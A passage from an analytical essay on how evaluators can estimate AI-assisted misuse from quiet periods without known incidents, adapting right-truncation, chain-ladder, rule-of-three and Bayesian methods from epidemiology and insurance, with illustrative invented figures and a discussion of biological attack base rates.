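Nobody has measured the trace probability, but an evaluator can estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results. The figures below are invented to show the method. They describe 1,000 violent attacks and 1,000 fraud campaigns, all prepared with AI. Each percentage is the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones hold, so multiplying them is correct.

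| Condition | Violent attack | Attacks left out of 1,000 | Fraud campaign | Campaigns left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody recognises and reports the harm as deliberate | 95% | 950 | 60% | 600 |
| Investigators identify a suspect | 90% | 855 | 10% | 60 |
| They look for AI use | 80% | 684 | 40% | 24 |
| The record still exists | 80% | 547 | 50% | 12 |
| They can tie it to the suspect | 90% | 492 | 80% | 10 |
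| Somebody publishes the link | 80% | 394 | 50% | 5 |

On these figures, q is about 0.39 for the attacks and about 0.005 for the frauds, so an outside evaluator would eventually hear of about two in five AI-assisted attacks but only one in 200 AI-assisted fraud campaigns. A developer that learns of every link the police make can leave out the last condition, which raises q to 0.49 for the attacks and 0.01 for the frauds. However, police do not always tell the developer, particularly if they found the chats on a phone.

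The gap between the results matters more than their exact values, and most of it comes from the difficulty of identifying fraudsters. Since q cannot be higher than the probability of any single condition, an evaluator who thinks that police identify the culprit in a tenth of fraud campaigns can conclude that q is at most 0.1 without estimating the other conditions.

The 80% chance that a record survives is an average over quick and slow attacks. If the chance were 90% for attacks within a month of the query and 60% for those that took eight months, q would be 0.44 for the quick attacks and 0.30 for the slow ones. A short observation window is also most likely to miss the slow attacks, so using a single value of q would make a window without incidents look more reassuring than it should.

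The multiplication also leaves out some other ways to find AI use. A provider that has flagged an account may recognise the user's name in the news, as apparently happened after Tumbler Ridge, or a suspect may confess to using a chatbot whose logs are gone. These raise q, probably more for violent crimes than for frauds, because violent suspects' names are more likely to appear in the news.

### Why q may be rising for violent crime

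The invented figures may be too low for a violent attack in 2026, because police have become much more interested in chatbot records. Lawyers told The Korea Herald (*What you ask AI could land you in court*) that investigators increasingly examine chats when they search a suspect's phone. One defence lawyer now reviews clients' ChatGPT conversations with them when he takes a case.

Requests to OpenAI show the same trend. OpenAI says it received 13 government requests for the content of chats in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 for the first half of 2026, about 11 times the number 18 months earlier. Growth in the number of users could explain part of the increase, and the figures do not separate violent crime from other offences. Anthropic reports far fewer government requests for content, with two, covering eight accounts,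 in the second half of 2025.

Chats can also be better evidence than other digital records. Jeong Doo-won, a professor of forensic science, told The Korea Herald that web searches are mostly keywords, while people write to a chatbot in full sentences that can preserve their intent. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and lawyer quoted by Levenson, says suspects often ask very direct questions because they believe nobody else will see them. Police use such records in less serious cases too. Tech Policy Press reports that investigators used ChatGPT messages to link a 19-year-old to a series of attacks on parked cars. In the messages, he had written about smashing windshields and getting away with it the year before.

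Suppose investigators now look for AI use in 95% of cases with a suspect, and 90% of the records survive because investigators ask for them sooner. With the other figures unchanged, q would rise from 0.39 to 0.53 for violent attacks. For fraud campaigns it would rise to only 0.02, because investigators would still not identify most culprits. An absence of known AI-assisted attacks would therefore be stronger evidence than it was two years ago, but an absence of known AI-assisted fraud would still be very weak evidence.

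The increase may not last. If suspects stop believing their chats are private, more of them may delete the records or run a model on their own computers. Lawmakers could also restrict police access, and strong restrictions could make chats much harder to obtain even when police already have a suspect. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for privacy protections for conversations with AI, and Levenson reports that others want a legal privilege like the one that covers conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, has warned against searches of a suspect's entire AI history.

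## Correcting for slow cases that have not yet appeared

Even when harms leave a trace, the known cases make the delay look shorter than it is, because they include recent misuse only if it led to harm quickly. A list of AI-assisted attacks made at the end of 2025 would have left out Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June, but the attack was still six weeks away.

Data collected before slow cases have come to light leave those cases out, a problem called *right truncation*. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with people in England who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in under 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in under five. Among the 304 deaths analysed, the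 average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days. Correcting for the missing slow cases with one common type of curve raised the average to 19 days, or to 36 with a faster rate of epidemic growth taken from an earlier study.

### Two speeds of harm

Suppose half of all harms take one month to come to light and half take 12, so the true average lag is 6.5 months. Ten of each kind begin every month, and all eventually become known.

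After 12 months, 240 harms have begun, but the only known cases are the 110 fast ones from the first 11 months, so the observed average lag is one month. After 18 months, the known cases include 60 slow harms from the first six months, but also 170 fast ones.

| Time since the first harms began | Fast harms known | Slow harms known | Observed average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 110 | 0 | 1.0 months |
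| 18 months | 170 | 60 | 3.9 months |
| 24 months | 230 | 120 | 4.8 months |
| 36 months | 350 | 240 | 5.5 months |
| 60 months | 590 | 480 | 5.9 months |

After 18 months, a simple remedy is to average the lags of only those harms that began in the first six months, all of which are now visible. That average is 6.5 months. This does not work after 12 months, because the records then look exactly as they would if every harm took one month.

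Growth in misuse makes the bias worse, because a larger share of the harms is recent. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) describes the same effect in an exponentially growing epidemic. If the number of new harms in the example doubled every six months, the observed average after 18 months would be only 2.5 months.

The bias can also make delays look too long. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that recent data contain too few short delays when an epidemic is shrinking. If a new safeguard stopped all new harms after a year, every case that came to light after month 13 would be a slow one. An evaluator who looked only at those cases would overestimate the delay.

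Deleted chats cause a further bias, and waiting does not remove it. If records survive for 90% of the fast harms but only 60% of the slow ones, the observed average will eventually settle at about 5.4 months.

### AIDS after blood transfusions

Researchers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to measure the time from HIV infection to an AIDS diagnosis. Data on people infected by blood transfusions were especially useful because hospitals could date the transfusion. But nobody knew how many people had caught the virus this way. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) explains that the researchers had information only on those who had already developed AIDS.

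Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, gave an average AIDS incubation period of 2.6 years among diagnosed cases and recognised that it was too low. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, cited a corrected estimate of 4.5 years, with wide uncertainty. They estimated an average of 8.2 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59, but about two years for younger children. A single average for all ages would have hidden that difference, and a single average for all AI misuse would similarly hide the difference in time lag between a voice-cloning scam and a weapons project.

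Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference based on retrospective ascertainment*, reanalysed the transfusion data and showed why the estimates varied so much. The total number of people infected and the median delay were both hard to estimate without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of delays. Many diagnoses within three years could equally mean that most infected people fell ill quickly, or that a much larger number had caught the virus and most would fall ill later.

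From sources other than the diagnosed cases, researchers already knew a lot about when HIV had spread through San Francisco's gay community. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) combined that knowledge with the dates of diagnosis and estimated a median of 9.8 years, with less uncertainty than earlier studies. The raw figure of 2.6 years was clearly far too low, although the correction does not account for the whole difference, because the raw figure was an average and came from different patients.

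### The method insurers use

Insurers have to set money aside for claims that are *incurred but not reported*, meaning the accident has happened but nobody has told the insurer yet. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) notes that estimating these claims is similar to estimating infections that have not yet been reported. A common method, the chain ladder, uses the growth of older groups of claims to predict the growth of newer ones.

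The method can be applied to AI-assisted fraud. The numbers below are invented. They count cases linked to one AI system by the end of December, and each row covers the cases whose decisive query was made in one quarter.

| Decisive query | Known by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Estimate for three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
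| January to March | 50 | 100 | 150 | 180 | 180 |
| April to June | 40 | 80 | 120 | | 144 |
| July to September | 60 | 120 | | | 216 |
| October to December | 50 | | | | 180 |

The three oldest groups together doubled from 150 cases to 300 in the quarter after they began. The two oldest then grew by a factor of 1.5, from 180 to 270, and the oldest grew by a factor of 1.2, from 150 to 180. If the newest group follows the same pattern, its 50 cases will become 50 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 180. In all, the investigator knows of 470 cases but should expect 720, which leaves 250 still to appear.

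The same factors also correct the delay figures. Of the 470 known cases, 200 (43%) came to light in the quarter they began. After correction, the share falls to 50 out of 180, or 28%.

Lagakos and colleagues approached the transfusion data by running time backwards. In the fraud example, this means starting with the cases known after three further quarters and asking what fraction appeared in the last of them. The answer is 30 out of 180. For the quarter before, it is 90 out of 270, using the two groups old enough to show it, and for the one before that it is 150 out of 300. Written as a formula, the share of delays no longer than t is

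F(t) = the product, over every later interval j, of (1 − Dⱼ/Mⱼ)

Here Dⱼ is the number of cases that appeared in interval j, and Mⱼ is the number that had appeared by the end of that interval, counting only groups old enough to have reached it. The example gives 5/6 × 2/3 × 1/2, which is again 28%. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) credits Hiabu with showing in 2017 that the insurers' growth factors correspond one-to-one with this backwards calculation, which is why the two results match.

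Both versions leave out any fraud that takes longer to appear than the oldest group has existed. If a fifth of all frauds take longer than that, the true total is 720 divided by 0.8, or 900, and the share that appears in the first quarter falls from 28% to 22%. The figure of a fifth is an assumption that can't be checked against the table.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An insurer has far more claims to work with than there are known cases of AI misuse. Even with 304 deaths, Seaman and colleagues had only 15 people who fell ill early enough for them to observe a delay of more than 34 days. They stopped checking their curves against the data at 31 days so that at least 20 people would contribute to the last step. If five violent attacks were grouped by the quarter in which they began, each group would have about one case, and one more attack could double a growth factor.

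The chain ladder method fails when there are no known cases, because zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero. It would predict no harm after any quiet window, even one of a single day. Insurers with sparse data can use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which chainladder-python's *Bornhuetter-Ferguson Technique* describes as adding the claims already reported to an expected number still to come. Suppose an evaluator expected ten harms from one quarter's use of a system, and 72% of them would normally still be hidden at the end of the quarter. With no known cases, the estimate is 7.2 harms still to come. That is a better estimate than zero, but it would be the same if five cases had already appeared. The method does not treat the absence of cases as evidence that the original expectation of ten was too high.

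Start dates are also much less certain for AI-assisted cases than for transfusion infections, and correcting for missing cases does not fix a wrong start date. The transfusion dataset described in *AIDS.DT* includes only 295 patients, all with consistent data and an infection that doctors could trace to one transfusion or a short series. Few AI-assisted cases would meet a similar standard. The start date for the Florida State University shooting could be March 2024, March 2025 or the day of the attack, depending on which message counts as the start.

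The chain ladder also assumes that new cases will come to light at the same speed as old ones. Police now ask for chat records much more often than they did in 2024, so recent cases may appear sooner. The old growth factors would then predict too many cases still to come. The transfusion data had a related gap, because doctors did not know about HIV before 1982 and nobody recorded the earlier cases. A person infected in 1978 would be missing if they fell ill in 1980 but could be included if they fell ill in 1984. AI-assisted crimes from 2023 may also be missing if the police did not think to look for chats.

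The calculation covers only cases that will eventually appear. Seaman and colleagues note that their methods also do not estimate how many people will never experience the final event. An evaluator therefore also needs the trace probability.

### Finding the long tail

An analyst can try to estimate the slowest cases by fitting a curve to the known ones and extending it, but this is risky. Seaman and colleagues fitted two types of curve under several assumptions, and their estimates of the share of deaths that took more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. The two types of curve looked much more alike over the period the data covered, so a good fit there did little to help choose between them. Seaman and colleagues also warn that a separate group of very slow cases could exist, as in the two-speed example. They suggest that for COVID-19 these might be patients kept alive for a long time on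 ventilators.

The results can also depend on small choices. *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991) reports median delays from 6.5 to 11 years, depending on the type of curve and on whether the data ended in 1987 or 1988.

It is better to estimate the tail, meaning the slow cases that have not yet appeared, from outside evidence. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The Estimation of Loss Development Tail Factors* lists the use of benchmark data among the main approaches. For AI misuse, the best benchmarks are cases that began before chatbots, such as the lone-actor terrorist plots that Schuurman studied, the Arizona remote-worker fraud and Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes. Aum prepared for five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, so no record of ChatGPT use could yet contain a delay that long.

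These benchmarks are too rough to give a single figure for the share of harms that take longer to appear than any in the data, and AI may have shortened some of the delays. An evaluator can instead repeat the calculation with a low, a middle and a high value for that share.

| Share of frauds slower than the oldest group | Estimated total | Share already known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 65% |
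| 5% | 758 | 62% |
| 20% | 900 | 52% |
| 40% | 1,200 | 39% |

The last column shows the share of that year's cases that have surfaced, which matters more than the average delay for judging a period without incidents. For a system released three months ago, the estimate would depend much more on the tail of the delay distribution, because the data could not contain any delay longer than three months.

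Insurers' estimates are also sensitive to the assumed reporting delay. In *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (2025), doubling the delay raised the estimated proportion of unreported claims by about 17%, and halving it cut the proportion by more than 25%. Changing the time insurers took to settle claims made almost no difference. Similarly, an evaluator needs to know when a fraudster's use of AI became public, but not how long the trial lasted.

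AI providers could improve on these estimates because they can see when serious requests were made, much as the San Francisco researchers knew when infections occurred. A provider can count the serious requests it flagged each month, including those that have not led to any known harm, and compare the pattern with the dates of later harms. The comparison would work only if flagged requests rose and fell with the requests that lead to harm. A better filter, for example, could increase the number of flags even if what users were trying to do had not changed.

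## Calculating what a quiet window can show

An evaluator who has estimated the distribution of delays and the trace probability can calculate how many harms are consistent with a quiet window. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The calculation puts numbers on these two questions. All the inputs below are illustrative, so how the answer changes with each input matters more than the answer itself.

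### The share that has had time to surface

Let F(u) be the probability that a harm comes to light within u months of the decisive query, assuming it leaves a trace. A harm set in motion on the first day of a window of length T has the whole window in which to surface, so its chance of doing so is F(T). A harm set in motion halfway through has a chance of F(T/2), and one set in motion on the last day has almost none. If people set harms in motion at a steady rate, the surfaced share is the plain average of these chances:

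G(T) = (1/T) × ∫ F(u) du, with the integral running from 0 to T

The simplest curve to try is the exponential, in which a harm that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing next month however long it has been hidden already. If the average delay is m months, F(u) = 1 − e^(−u/m), and the integral gives

G(T) = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

Suppose the average delay is eight months, perhaps four for preparation and another four before the AI use becomes public. For a three-month window, m/T is 2.67 and the last bracket is 0.313. Their product is 0.83, so G is 0.17.

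| Length of window | Chance that a harm begun on the first day has surfaced, F(T) | Share of all harms begun in the window that have surfaced, G(T) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31% | 17% |
| 6 months | 53% | 30% |
| 12 months | 78% | 48% |
| 24 months | 95% | 68% |

An evaluator who uses the middle column will overestimate how informative the window is, because most harms begin after the first day. Even after a year, more than half of the harms that began in that year are still hidden.

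The shape of the curve matters most for short windows. If every harm took exactly eight months to come to light, the average delay would be the same, but G would be zero at three months and 33% at 12. By 24 months it would be 67%, almost the same as for the exponential curve. The 17% at three months therefore depends on assuming that some harms come to light very quickly.

### The rule of three

As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, surgeons began to report series of operations without a death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

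The 3 is the expected number of events at which the chance of seeing none is about 5%. If events happen independently and the expected number is λ, that chance is e^(−λ). With any larger expected number, at least one event would occur more than 95% of the time.

A medical example shows how little a clean record can rule out. An old contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a report on a new agent describes no reactions in 167 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, note that the rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate at 1.8%. That is 12 times the old agent's known rate, so the clean record doesn't show that the new agent is any safer.

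For a quiet window, the rule limits the number of harms that would have been recorded. If people set N harms in motion, the expected number recorded by the end of the window is N × q × G(T). Setting this equal to 3 gives

N = 3 / (q × G(T))

With a trace probability of 0.3, the limit for a three-month window is 3 / (0.3 × 0.166), or about 60 harms.

| Quiet window | Upper limit on harms set in motion | The same limit per month |
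|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60 | 20 |
| 6 months | 34 | 5.6 |
| 12 months | 21 | 1.7 |
| 24 months | 15 | 0.6 |

The monthly figures give a fairer comparison, because a longer window covers more use of the system. The monthly limit from a quiet year is about one-twelfth of the limit from a quiet quarter, because a year has four times as many months and the share of harms that have had time to surface is about three times as large.

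The limit changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Trace probability | Average delay | Limit after 3 quiet months | Limit after 12 quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 months | 7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 months | 20 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 24 months | 56 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 2 months | 21 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 8 months | 60 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 24 months | 167 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 2 months | 620 | 360 |
| 0.01 | 8 months | 1,800 | 620 |
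| 0.01 | 24 months | 5,000 | 1,400 |

If harms surface quickly and nearly always leave a trace, three months without a recorded incident is useful evidence. If only one harm in a hundred is ever linked to AI, which is possible for fraud, hundreds could still have occurred in a year with no recorded incidents. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents say they have had no burglaries, burglary there is rare, but the same answer from only 10% is much weaker evidence.

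Sometimes the inputs are too uncertain to support any figure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn against treating sparse or missing data as an absence of harm. They recommend that analysts abstain when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100. If an evaluator knows only that the trace probability for fraud lies between 0.0005 and 0.1, the limit varies by a factor of 200, so by that standard the evaluator should not report a limit.

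### A limit is not an estimate

Health officials faced a similar problem in the spring of 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus reached the United States and Canada. Early reports from Mexico suggested the virus was dangerous, but neither country attributed a death to it in the first ten days after the World Health Organization declared a public health emergency. In *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009) worked out what an absence of deaths could show that early.

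Nishiura and colleagues used 42 confirmed US cases up to 21 April, with no deaths. The plain rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 7%. But in earlier outbreaks death came nine days after the first symptoms on average, and many of the US patients had only just fallen ill. Their correction implies that only about 30% of any eventual deaths would have happened by 21 April, which raised the limit to 21%. Canada had 91 cases by 24 April, for which the plain rule would give about 3%. But cases were growing faster there, so a smaller share of any eventual deaths would have happened, and the corrected limit was 17%.

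By 1 May, two of the 399 confirmed US patients had died, and the corrected estimate of the death rate was 1.2%. The earlier absence of deaths had not shown that the virus was harmless, but the 21% limit was far above the later estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same drawback in drug safety, where the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a quiet quarter can be compatible with 60 harms even when 60 harms are unlikely.

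Nishiura and colleagues also knew how many people were at risk, which an outside evaluator of an AI system usually doesn't know. If a provider found 1,000 people making serious misuse queries in three months, and the other inputs stayed the same, the limit of 60 harms would mean that at most about 6% of those people were on their way to causing harm. Without that count, the evaluator can put an upper limit on the number of harms but not on how dangerous each query is.

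### Growth in use

The formula for G assumes that people set harms in motion at a steady rate. If use is growing, a larger share of the harms is recent, so G is lower.

Suppose use doubles every eight months and the number of harms set in motion grows with it. With an average delay of eight months, G after 12 months is 42%, compared with 48% without growth, and the upper limit is 24 harms instead of 21. The gap in G is wider after 24 months, when it is 54% instead of 68%.

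With steady use, G eventually approaches 100%. With steady growth it never does, because new misuse keeps outnumbering old. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, derive the general result for epidemics, and Nishiura and colleagues use it too. If use grows at a rate of r per month and delays are exponential with an average of m months, the surfaced share settles at

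1 / (1 + r × m)

A doubling time of eight months gives an r of 0.087, and the share of harms that have become visible settles at 59%. Even after ten years of such growth, about two-fifths of all the harms set in motion would still be hidden. Britton and Scalia Tomba give an example with figures close to those of the West African Ebola epidemic. If cases double every 20 days and death comes an average of nine days after notification, dividing deaths by cases gives only 76% of the true death rate.

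The correction worked when Nishiura and colleagues applied it to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where 17.2% of patients eventually died. Using data up to 27 March, early in the outbreak, they estimated a death rate of 18.1%, with a range of 10.5% to 28.1%. Their estimates from the very first days were too high.

The result depends only slightly on the shape of the delay curve. *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting* gives a version for delays that vary less than exponential ones. If the spread is half that of exponential delays with the same eight-month average, the share settles at 53% instead of 59%.

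Use of a new system may also grow much faster in its first weeks than any smooth curve suggests. An evaluator with monthly counts doesn't need a growth curve. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* sets out a formula that multiplies each day's cases by the chance that their outcome has had time to appear, and an evaluator can do the same with misuse queries. Suppose a provider finds 10 serious queries in the first month, 20 in the second and 70 in the third. If each arrives in the middle of its month, the chance that it has already led to a visible harm is 27% of its eventual value for queries from the first month, 17% for the second and 6% for the third. The weighted average is 10%, compared with 17% for steady use, and the upper limit rises from 60 harms to 97.

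A quiet window can provide better evidence about the risk per user when a system is growing than when it is small and its use is steady, because more users mean more chances for a harm to surface. But growth also means that more harm could still be on its way, and a regulator deciding whether to allow wider release needs to know how much.

### When no harm could have appeared yet

For harms with a minimum delay, G can be exactly zero. If a harm cannot surface within 12 months of the decisive query, F is zero up to that point, so G is also zero for any window of 12 months or less. Calculating the limit then means dividing 3 by zero, so a window this short sets no limit.

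Having more users makes six months without incidents stronger evidence only if the harm can appear within that time. For a fast scam, a quiet six months with 500 million users is stronger evidence than one with 5 million. For a harm that cannot appear for a year, the expected number of visible incidents in six months is zero with either number of users, so the larger number adds no evidence.

The exponential curve hides this problem because it allows some harm to appear on the first day. Suppose a weapons project needs at least 12 months and then takes another eight on average to surface, with the extra time following an exponential curve. For a six-month window, the correct G is zero, but an ordinary exponential curve with the same 20-month average delay would give 14%. After 24 months, only projects begun in the first year could have surfaced, and 48% of those would have, so G is 24%.

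An evaluator should therefore calculate a separate limit for each kind of harm. If a developer says in one statement that it knows of no serious harm from voice-cloning scams or weapons projects, readers may overestimate how much the window shows about weapons projects, which take longer to cause harm.

### How much a quiet window should change a belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the incident rate, but not the probability that the system is harmful. To estimate that probability, the evaluator has to start with a prior belief about whether the system is harmful and update it on the evidence from the quiet window.

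Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system sets five harms in motion every quarter, and an 80% chance that it sets none in motion. As before, the trace probability is 0.3 and the average delay is eight months. If the system is harmful, the expected number of recorded harms after three months is 5 × 0.3 × 0.166, or 0.25. The chance of a quiet window is then e^(−0.25), or 78%. If the system is harmless, the chance of a quiet window is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is harmful is now

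(0.20 × 0.78) / (0.20 × 0.78 + 0.80 × 1) = 16%

After three quiet months, the evaluator's estimate falls from 20% to 16%. It is 9% after six months and 1.4% after 12. The later months have more effect because by then the harmful system would have set more harms in motion, and more of them would have surfaced.

If every harm were visible at once and always linked to AI, three quiet months would be enough to lower the estimate to 0.2%. The delay and the missing traces both contribute to the difference:

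| Assumption | Probability that the system is harmful after 3 quiet months |
|---|---|
| Every harm is visible at once and leaves a trace | 0.2% |
| No delay, but only 30% of harms leave a trace | 5% |
| Every harm leaves a trace, but delays average 8 months | 10% |
| Delays average 8 months and only 30% leave a trace | 16% |

In this example, a quiet window is evidence that the system is harmless, because a harmless system is more likely to produce one. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the window has lasted and how visible the harms would be. If no harm could have appeared yet, the chance of a quiet window is 100% whether or not the system is harmless, so the estimate stays at 20%.

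The fall to 1.4% after a year is only limited reassurance, because the harmful system in this example sets 20 harms in motion a year. If it set only one in motion, a quiet year would lower the estimate from 20% to just 18%. A single mass-casualty attack in a year would be a disaster, but a quiet year is almost as likely with that rate of harm as without it. If the system set 20 harms in motion a year but the trace probability were 0.005, as in the invented figures for fraud campaigns, the estimate would fall only to 19%.

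Considering only one harmful rate is also unrealistic, because a quiet window rules out frequent harms sooner than infrequent ones. Suppose the evaluator divides the original 20% equally between a rate of one harm a quarter and a rate of five. After a quiet year, the probability of five a quarter has fallen from 10% to 0.6%, but the probability of one a quarter has fallen only to 6.5%. The total is about 7%, five times the 1.4% found with the single rate.

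### Choosing where to start

The 20% is a judgement, and another evaluator might choose a different figure. With a starting belief of 50%, the estimate would be 44% after three quiet months and 5% after 12. A quiet window of a given length changes the odds by the same factor whatever the starting belief, so evaluators who disagree about the system can still agree on how much to adjust the odds.

Winkler and colleagues show that choosing a neutral starting assumption doesn't avoid the judgement when the number of events is zero. Several standard assumptions are meant to contain little or no information about the risk. For the 167 patients given the new contrast agent, these assumptions produce 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%, so the answer depends largely on which one is chosen.

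They recommend using what people already know. If the new agent probably resembles the old one, an analyst might start with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit is then 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Both calculations use the same 167 patients, and most of the reassurance comes from the old agent's record. An evaluator of an AI system should likewise say how much of a low estimate comes from the quiet window and how much from the starting belief.

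Using the upper limit in place of an estimate is not always cautious either, because a pessimistic assumption about a test can make an illness look less likely. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three researchers, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives before her. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the false positive rate was at the upper limit given by the rule of three, and 5.3% if it was at the researchers' best estimate.

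The same could happen in a comparison between two AI systems. Suppose a developer uses the limit of 60 harms a quarter as the baseline for its old system, although the true number is close to zero. A new system that sets 30 harms in motion each quarter would then look like an improvement.

### The rarity of biological attacks

Some people argue that AI models pose little biological risk because biological attacks have been so rare for decades. This is a serious argument, and it is based on a much longer window than the few months since a model's release.

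Olvera gives the best version of this argument in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, based on interviews with biosecurity professionals. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Biological weapons are hard to make and suit very few purposes, because an attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects. For almost any aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI makes those attacks easier to plan too, so it may not make biological weapons comparatively more attractive.

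Many people already have much of the relevant knowledge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them in an attack. If so many trained people have caused so few attacks, a chatbot that gives others part of that training might not cause many either.

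Long delays are a weak objection to this, because over 40 years G would be about 88% even if attacks took an average of five years to come to light. Some attacks may have passed for natural outbreaks, as the one in Oregon nearly did, but most hidden projects from the 1980s and 1990s would have surfaced by now. The historical record is good evidence that successful biological attacks were rare before AI.

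The 40-year record is much weaker evidence about models that people have used for months, because nearly all of those years passed before anyone could ask a capable AI system for help. Like the record of the old contrast agent, it gives a sensible starting belief about the new situation but cannot show whether AI has changed the rate. Only the time since release can show that, and for slow weapons projects, G over that time may still be zero. An evaluator who has already used the decades of rarity to choose a low starting belief shouldn't count them again as part of the quiet window.

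Even if attacks were visible at once, a few years without one would not show whether AI had raised the risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a 0.15% chance per year at present (range 0.02% to 1.4%) that an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The chance would rise to about 1% a year (range 0.15% to 13%) if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower median estimates, 0.1% at present and 0.6% with AI's help.

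If Righetti's central figures are right, the chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.85% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one, so a quiet year would barely help distinguish the two rates. By the rule of three, it would take 300 quiet years to rule out a rate of 1% a year. The difference still matters, because he estimates that it would raise expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

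### Few attempts or long delays

Incidents could be rare because hardly anyone tries to cause them, or because attempts take a long time to produce results. The historical record favours the first explanation. According to Righetti, the usual account is that people rarely attempt epidemic terrorism partly because it is technically difficult. If the difficulty has deterred people, a tool that reduces it could increase the number of attempts. But if most capable people have no wish to do it, as Olvera's interviews suggest, the number might hardly change.

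There have been too few biological attacks to settle which barrier matters most, so it is hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what has stopped people. Batalis says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, whereas researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks.

The answer also depends on how many people have so far been capable of an attack. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard it is to turn an assembled genome into a live virus and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

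The fewer people who have been capable of an attack, the less a period without attacks shows about how willing capable people are to attack. Suppose 50 people had been capable for the past 20 years and none had attacked. That is 1,000 person-years, so by the rule of three the yearly chance that a capable person attacks could be as high as 0.3%. If AI made another 10,000 people capable and they were just as willing, the record would be compatible with up to 30 attacks a year. If 10,000 people had been capable all along, the same 20 years without an attack would cover 200,000 person-years, and the upper limit for another 10,000 people would be one attack every six or seven years.

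Newly capable people might be more or less willing to attack than the experts. Righetti assumes that a wet-lab biology PhD who can make a virus is several times more likely to try than a capable person with less training. In his scenario, AI increases the number of capable people about elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold. Olvera accepts that the situation could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or economic upheaval left more people wanting to cause harm.

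Few attempts and long delays can both produce a quiet period after a model's release. This example compares two situations in which every attack leaves a trace. In the first, somebody begins a successful project once every ten years on average, and the attack becomes visible a month later. In the second, people begin an average of ten successful projects a year, but each takes 18 months to become visible. The chance of a quiet first year is 91% in the first situation and 100% in the second, so a quiet year is slightly more likely in the far more dangerous situation. After three years, the chance that no attack has become visible is still 75% in the first situation, but less than one in a million in the second.

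## Deciding how long to wait and what to watch meanwhile

An evaluator can also run these calculations in reverse, choosing the rate of harm they need to rule out and working out how many months without incidents that would take.

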